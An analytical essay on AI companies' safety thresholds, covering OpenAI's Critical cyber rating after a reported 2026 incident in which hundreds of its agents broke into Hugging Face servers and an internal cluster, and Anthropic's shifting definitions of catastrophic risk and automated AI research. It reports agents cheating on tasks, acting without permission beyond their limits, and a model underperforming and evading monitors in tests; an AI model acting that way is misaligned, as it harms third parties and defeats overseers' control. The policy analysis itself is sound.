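Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the models' behavior. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates the study covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

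OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks and had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their method too. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied some private data and code. According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity did not affect OpenAI's customer data or services. Nothing in the published accounts suggests damage close to OpenAI's figure for severe harm. The lack of such damage does not count against a Critical rating, because the rating depends on what a model can do.

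Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. When a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in late June, the people on call advised them that they did not need to stop it.

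On July 19, agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. This is relevant to the purpose of the Critical threshold because the framework lists "OpenAI infrastructure" among the systems whose hacking could lead to catastrophe.

### The argument that the July models were Critical

On July 25, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several specialists thought the models had crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the research model met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought the model met the criteria on a plain reading of the policy, because it had worked by itself over a weekend and combined several zero-days.

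Johnson also said it was unclear whether the exploits covered "all severity levels", which is the best reason in the threshold's wording to doubt that it was met. He said the threshold might require something more severe, such as control of a computer's kernel, the core of its operating system.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. On July 28, OpenAI added that after its investigation it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. In its August 26 summary, OpenAI described the intrusion as a "warning shot" but did not say whether the research model was Critical. METR's study could not settle this because it examined what the agents did and why. On September 1, OpenAI called a different model the first it had designated Critical, which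 implied that the research model had never received the label.

The case under the first condition is fairly weak. The published accounts describe zero-days in Hugging Face's platform and in a software tool that OpenAI ran internally, and two systems are hardly "many". A service for sharing datasets is also probably not a "critical system" in the way that a power grid is. OpenAI's technical report partly answers Johnson's question about the kernel. Agents did exploit a kernel flaw inside OpenAI's network, but the flaw was already public, so it was not a zero-day.

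The second condition fits the facts much better, and it does not contain the phrase that worried Johnson. The agents planned and carried out a whole attack without direction, and nobody had given them the goal of breaking into Hugging Face. The attack used new zero-days, which the framework gives as an example of novelty, and OpenAI said the incident showed that models can find "novel attack paths in real-world systems". OpenAI's technical report also describes the intrusion in nearly the same words as the threshold, including "hardened". It says that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

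Two objections remain. The first is that some of the defenses were poor. The agents found working credentials in public, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that they launched the main attack through an unsecured service belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. The second is that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, as Forlini also reported. The failures matter less than the poor defenses, because the threshold depends on whether a model can succeed and sets no limit on attempts.

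The other objection is that the framework rates a model, while hundreds of agents carried out the intrusion, some running on a second model. METR found that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. But when OpenAI later tested another model for Critical capability, it allowed up to 64 subagents to work on a task, so it does not treat the use of multiple agents as disqualifying. On the published evidence, the research model probably met the second condition, and if OpenAI disagrees, it has not explained why.

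### The evidence on Astra

The model OpenAI designated was Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Another model from the same family took part in the July 19 activity inside OpenAI's network, though it relied on material left behind by earlier agents.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. By September 1, after more testing, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, gives the evidence.

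Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI warned that Astra's memory of flaws from its training data might have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and found and used two zero-days while doing it.

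The most relevant tests used real, widely deployed software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and asked it to break into a browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access and broke into the kernel within 12 hours.

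Irregular, the outside firm that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

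OpenAI's kernel test produced the kind of exploit Johnson had said might be necessary, and it is strong evidence that Astra could find severe flaws without expert guidance. The evidence for "many" comes from combining different tests, several of which used isolated pieces of software. Whether Astra met the "hardened" part of the definition is in doubt only if the word means "fully hardened", as Irregular used that phrase. The framework allows OpenAI to decide by "holistic judgment", so OpenAI did not need to show that Astra met each part of the definition separately.

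OpenAI listed both conditions but did not say which one Astra met. Its plain-language explanation is closer to the first. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This version omits "all severity levels" and "critical systems", and it seems to allow more human involvement than "without human intervention". A summary can reasonably omit details, but these omissions may matter because the July research model would come much closer to meeting this version than the original.

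### What OpenAI paused

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The table lists OpenAI's conclusions alongside the work it stopped or resumed.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| July 25 | No public rating for the research model | Stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives |
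| August 7 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Astra may be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release; kept its largest planned run on hold; continued some Astra training |
| August 28 | No change announced | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Still held back some small experimental runs |
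| September 3 | Safeguards are sufficient | Released Astra |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI said that the new security work had delayed its frontier research. However, the pause may not have been the halt that the framework requires. OpenAI later said it had paused "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's, to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face incident, a reason that would have applied even if Astra had reached only the High level.

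### Did OpenAI meet its duty to halt?

On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop all development of Astra once it had good reason to think the model was Critical, and could resume only after it had settled on safeguards for that level. On August 7 it instead paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, and on August 18 it said some Astra training was continuing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a plan to "slow down development", whereas the framework's word is "halt".

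In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. By the same standard, "cannot rule out" should have triggered the Critical duties on August 7, though OpenAI could reply that they did not begin until it made the designation on September 1. If the duties begin only when a company is certain, it could finish training a model before the rule against training it takes effect.

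A looser reading gives more weight to "until we have specified". If OpenAI had already settled on adequate controls, it did not need to halt and could continue any work that followed them. Its August 7 announcement listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. On this reading, OpenAI may well have complied, and arguably did more than required by holding back its largest run.

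The looser reading is fair, since the clause was written to stop only unsafe development. But it makes the promise much weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could avoid any halt by specifying the safeguards on the day it found the capability. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the August controls met "a Critical standard", because the framework never describes one. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had defined the new requirements over the preceding weeks and had only started to implement them. It may have had a complete standard by August 7, but it has not shown that it did.

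OpenAI came much closer to a strict halt with the research model, which had already attacked another company but which OpenAI never publicly rated. It stopped all training and use of the model, then locked its files away. Its response to the model it formally called Critical was more gradual.

### What "sufficiently minimize" allowed

OpenAI could end the halt by settling on safeguards, but release required it to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided. OpenAI announced that judgment on September 1, in the same post as the designation, and released Astra two days later.

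Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking functions at first. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors are supposed to catch harmful requests that Astra does not refuse.

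OpenAI had to consider the model acting on its own as well as people misusing it. It used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the behavior that caused the July intrusion, but OpenAI later added a warning that observing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

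However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's internal monitors. OpenAI noted that these results came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Still, OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second layer of defense, and the framework sets no level of remaining risk that would have required the company to wait.

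OpenAI also planned its safeguards around a broader range of scenarios than its harm threshold covers. One was an attack on international finance with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could cost far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in its definition of severe harm. To OpenAI's credit, this suggests that the people planning safeguards considered some disasters below the threshold.

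### What more facts could settle

Some of the July dispute was factual. A full list of the flaws would show how severe they were, and a security audit could show how well Hugging Face had protected its systems. OpenAI could also have given the research model the browser and operating-system tests it gave Astra, which would have shown whether the intrusion was a lucky success against a few weak points or a sign of an ability the model could use on many targets.

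But a person who knew every detail of the intrusion could still be unsure whether to call the model Critical, because those details don't determine how many systems count as "many", where "reasonably hardened" ends and "hardened" begins, or whether "all severity levels" means every level. Somebody has to decide these cases, which fall in what Hart called the penumbra.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network seemed to be pressing for such a decision. He told Nolan that if a model could escape, exploit an unknown flaw and attack another company without being Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". He was arguing that a useful threshold should cover an event like this one. That is close to a metalinguistic negotiation, because his complaint would stand even if the model did not meet the existing definition.

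OpenAI did not address the argument in July, but it decided part of the question when it designated Astra Critical. It accepted a collection of results as enough for "many", and it did not require success against targets that Irregular considered fully hardened. Applying the same approach to the research model would strengthen the case that this model was Critical too, although a major browser and an operating-system kernel are probably harder targets than the systems the research model broke into. OpenAI could make the next case easier to judge by stating how many systems are enough and which kinds count as hardened, without revealing how to attack any of them.

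## Anthropic's "catastrophic risk": from a body count to plain meaning

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier AI safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not otherwise occur. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses much the same figures, but without Anthropic's conditions about direct causation and what would have happened without the model.

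Both conditions are hard to apply. Suppose a terrorist follows a model's instructions and releases a toxin that kills 5,000 people. If "directly" is read strictly, the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths, yet help with biological weapons was one of the main dangers Anthropic wrote the policy to address. Now suppose a rival company's model would have given the same instructions. The attack would have happened anyway, so it would not count against Anthropic's model. If the terrorist had used the rival's model instead, the attack would not count against that model either.

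### The definition in version 3.4

Anthropic has since dropped the figures and both conditions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, uses "catastrophic risk" in "its plain meaning" (footnote 1). By this Anthropic generally means the worst harms that advanced AI could cause, and its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, which has much lower figures, in separate compliance documents. Its policy page, last updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current.

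In everyday speech, "catastrophe" also covers events that don't threaten human survival, such as an air crash or an earthquake that kills several hundred people. Anthropic's footnote is therefore partly a stipulation, in Brun's sense, even though it appeals to ordinary usage. The toxin's death toll of 5,000 was large enough for the 2023 definition, but it is unclear whether it is large enough now.

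The rest of the policy suggests that Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for smaller disasters than the ones it mentions. The policy covers chemical weapons, for instance, and a chemical attack could kill thousands of people but would probably not destabilize global systems.

The meaning of "catastrophic risk" helps determine which dangers Anthropic studies. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report explaining how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. Version 3.4 of the policy requires these reports to cover at least four: two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. In version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with a mention of hacking as an ability under assessment. Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,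 an analysis for the research group GovAI, that Anthropic gave no reason for the removals. They guessed that it no longer thought these risks likely to lead to catastrophic harm.

After the events of July, it is striking that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, an ability that led OpenAI to call a model Critical. Anthropic tests for hacking and has safeguards against it, but manages them outside the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called this arrangement "more than a little nuts", but allowed that it might work out in practice.

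### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic separates weapons that people already know how to make from new ones:

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| What the model must be able to do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design through to release |
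| Potential damage | "Catastrophic", with no figure or comparison | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What Anthropic plans to do | Keep its current safeguards or improve on them | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use; identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers |

The current safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and controls against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said at the time that the company's modeling suggested a novice might be able to make "something like COVID" or an unusually dangerous flu. If so, a non-novel weapon could do as much damage as a novel one. The two thresholds differ mainly in who needs the help and how much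 of the work the model must do.

In July 2026, Anthropic treated another model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help with non-novel weapons but not novel ones, though the tests don't settle the question. According to Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, that model scored 0.47 on a set of virology questions, while experts averaged 0.22. But Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

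The uncertainty is about what a novice could do with the model's answers. A more precise definition of catastrophe would not reduce it, even if Anthropic specified the exact number of deaths.

### What changed in May 2026

Version 3.3 of the policy changed the threshold for novel weapons on May 26. Before then, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons that could cause damage far beyond that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Now the model must be able to replace a scarce specialist, and the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's.

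Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the new text, it identifies that concern as a shortage of experts, which it considers the main barrier to developing new weapons. In the report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a "clarification" of what it had always intended. It added that its earlier arguments that particular models fell below the old threshold would also show that they fell below the new one.

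Mowshowitz disagreed. He called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and said the change weakened the policy. He thought a team faces many obstacles in making a new weapon, and that a model that removed several of them could be dangerous without matching a leading virologist. He also doubted that a team would need the model's help with the whole process. He could see why somebody might prefer the new position, and objected most to the word "clarification".

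He is right about the word, because a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing anyone could cross the old threshold but not the new one. But "strictly harder" is not quite right, since Anthropic also lowered the amount of damage required. A model that could replace a top specialist in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, and no deadlier, would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Such a model is probably rarer, because models are likely to become very useful to experts before they can replace the best of them. The change therefore most likely delays when a model crosses the threshold.

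Anthropic's claim that its earlier arguments still apply is more convincing. It had placed Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model that spring, below the old threshold because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing among hypotheses. Those weaknesses would hinder designing a COVID-scale weapon about as much as designing a worse one. But the argument covers only models with the same weaknesses. For a later model, Anthropic could report the result under both versions of the threshold to show whether the rewording had made a difference. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to disclose it if Claude Opus 4.8 had crossed only the old threshold, though he did not believe that it had.

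### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

The February rewrite had already changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold required a set of safeguards, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

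The promise always had exceptions. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite for Anthropic, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

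Since version 3.0, Anthropic has set out two responses to each threshold: its own plan, which it intends to follow whatever other companies do, and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For novel weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if a well-funded group tries to steal the model or get around its safeguards. That would probably require security against theft by governments. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only to keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ones and to advise policymakers.

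The company also sets itself public goals in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic has acted on at least one. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that, by the company's own assessment, it had met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons classifiers.

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, every relevant competitor can make such a case and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed the novel weapons threshold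 but could not automate research would not trigger either commitment. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

### The collective-action argument and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe as a result. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

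Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that the ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It said one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone, and cited a report by the research organization RAND that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

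Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real but think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning because of what Anthropic would have given up, and it might have moved governments and competitors to act. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was unacceptable and then justified a release, the warning would have much less effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

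They came to view the rewrite more favorably than they had at first. They reasoned that keeping the promise and using the exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that the company be open about what it would do.

The collective-action argument is weakest where Anthropic is ahead. If its newest model is the only one that can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, holding it back would keep that help out of reach for a time, whatever other companies did. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for models that could automate AI research, since it promises to delay them when it has a clear lead. It has not explained why a model that is dangerous only because it can help with weapons should be treated differently.

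Events later in the year have answered some of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would limit the pace of development. Williams and Freund had asked for this kind of advocacy. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic is evidently willing to accept some of the disadvantages of slowing down alone. But the pause covers only general release, and the company can end it when it chooses. Amodei still opposes a pause in development.

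### The case for an unquantified definition

One argument for plain meaning is that it gives developers less reason to understate risk. If a policy covers only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a forecast of 900, and such forecasts are so uncertain that an analyst could defend either figure. Under Anthropic's wording, the difference between 900 and 1,000 deaths has no special importance.

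A general term can also cover dangers that are hard to measure in deaths. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI concerns irreversible sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. The 2023 definition would have handled this case poorly, because nobody would die immediately and the eventual harm might come about through so many steps that it would be odd to call it "directly caused" by the first model.

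A less convincing argument against a numerical threshold is that the science cannot yet support one. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it was not feasible to make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm. That is a good reason not to promise that the chance of a disaster will stay below some percentage, but a company can choose how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic without estimating how likely one is.

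### The case against it

The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell when the definition applies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. However, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Without a numerical threshold, a company has no reason to shade its forecast down to 900 deaths, but it can decide that 5,000 deaths are not "catastrophic" in the sense it meant.

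Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's work. METR reviewed the section of the February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. It published its review of the version it first received, along with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The oversight trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, but a full review is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers can say whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but they have no agreed standard for whether a harm is large enough to count as catastrophic.

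Much also depends on what the company chooses to disclose, and when. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 revealed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for a large group of users for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious finding in the report. Anthropic deserves credit for including it, but the public learned of the gap four months after it had closed. A numerical definition of catastrophe would not have revealed the gap sooner, because the failure was in the safeguards.

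Anthropic could also make "catastrophic risk" easier to check without using numbers, by naming past disasters that would count and others that would not. It has already tied the novel weapons threshold to COVID-19, an event whose scale is well known. The 1984 Bhopal gas leak, for example, killed thousands of people but left global systems intact. If Anthropic stated whether an attack on that scale would be catastrophic, readers would know whether the policy still covers what it covered in 2023.

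## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and its repeated rewording

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace the company's research staff, or if automation roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. The threshold does not specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage. It is the only threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy that can require Anthropic to delay a model. The company reworded it three times between February and July 2026.

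### Why speed counts as a danger

The threshold concerns fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because models are probably best at it and partly because faster AI research could bring on the other dangers quickly. If a model helps build a better model, the better one can speed up the next round of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company calls this recursive self-improvement and says it is "not inevitable".

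Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the harms that Anthropic expects from the acceleration of AI research. An authoritarian government could turn a growing lead in AI into a lasting military advantage, or models with dangerous goals could use new technology to take control from people. It might be too late to act by the time anyone could count deaths from either, which is a good reason to watch for the acceleration instead.

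One weak point in the reasoning is that automating research might not speed up progress much. In the 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson suggested that software might improve ten times as fast once AI could fully automate AI research, but he warned that bottlenecks such as diminishing returns might prevent this. Another is that faster progress in AI may be slow to reach other fields. One specialist whom Anthropic interviewed for its August 2026 Risk Report estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by only 10 percent.

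METR criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that AI could do unlimited harm without extreme acceleration. A threshold based on speed may therefore flag harmless fast progress and miss dangerous slower progress.

### The two levels of March 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split an earlier threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic then had to protect the model against theft by non-state attackers and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. A model reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration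 in the rate of effective scaling". That level required, at minimum, protection against theft by governments.

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements that get more out of the same computing power. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase, and improvements made after the main training were equivalent to another 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year, or 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. AI R&D-5 applied if the world's most capable model made a 1,000-fold gain in one year, or if Anthropic projected that it would.

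The policy also required Anthropic to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds, and to act as though the model had crossed them if it could not. As a shortcut, Anthropic could show that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but this works only while models fail at such tasks.

### The February 2026 finding on Claude Opus 4.6

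On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the written explanation that AI R&D-4 would have required. Anthropic had also strengthened its protections against theft in 2025, so a finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have changed little.

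By the February Risk Report, Anthropic's evidence had become more subjective. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied on a survey of its own staff about whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had few respondents and coarse answer options. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

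### "Compress two years" and its two readings

Two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. In its safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the new threshold as "similar in spirit" to the old one. It believed that several of its past models would meet the new threshold, so this time the rewording covered more models. However, the new threshold requires little beyond reporting on the risk.

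AI R&D-5 became the threshold for automated research. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had dropped the reference to effective scaling and the 1,000-fold figure, so the phrase could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive.

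An example Anthropic later gave helps show how much these differ. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the yearly gain becomes 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, and algorithms therefore improve at twice the usual rate while computing power grows as before, algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year and computing power triples. The total gain is 27-fold, or only a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81 with computing power still tripling, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one. This example already favors the productivity reading, because it assumes that doubling researchers' output doubles the rate at which algorithms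 improve, and it may not.

### The repair in April and Claude Mythos Preview

On April 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the threshold refers to overall progress. Anthropic said the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the changelog listed "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Under one of these changes, a model would also cross the threshold if it could replace the entire research staff.

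In its April safety report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident than before. According to hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic had observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain. That would easily have met the threshold on the productivity reading, but Anthropic argued that it was well short of what would be needed to double overall progress.

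Using an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic also found that its models' capabilities had begun to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. Most of that range would count as a doubling. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains to specific advances by human researchers. It added that the trend reflected the work that went into building Mythos Preview and was not evidence of how much the model would speed up later research.

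The April wording mostly restored what Anthropic had lost when it shortened the definition in February. The 2025 version had measured effective scaling, not productivity, and had asked whether a model could "cause" the acceleration. The timing looks convenient, because Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading in the same month that it reported on a model that would have crossed the threshold under that reading, but the reading it kept was the older one.

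### The test since July

Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. A model can now cross it in either of two ways:

1. **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic had seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, rather than from more staff or computing power. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

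In July, Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest past rate and strengthened the final condition, which had previously required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross.

Anthropic reworded the threshold partly to exclude an edge case. Suppose research would be slowing down without AI, perhaps because the easiest discoveries have already been made, and AI makes up the difference. AI would then be speeding up research dramatically even though overall progress was constant.

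The table shows the comparison, taking a ninefold yearly gain as the fastest past rate. The ratio between two rates is the ratio of the logarithms of their yearly gains. A ninefold gain is therefore twice the progress of a threefold gain, since 3 × 3 = 9 and log 9 / log 3 = 2.

| Situation | Yearly gain without AI | Yearly gain with AI | Rate compared with no AI | Rate compared with fastest past rate |
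|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles | 9-fold | 81-fold | 2 times | 2 times |
| Progress stays constant | 3-fold | 9-fold | 2 times | 1 time |
| Progress slows | 2-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 times | 0.8 times |

All three situations pass the April version, which compared progress only with what would happen without AI, but only the first passes the July version. AI can add a great deal to progress without bringing it to an unusual speed, so the difference resembles Carnap's distinction between raising a probability and raising it to a fixed level.

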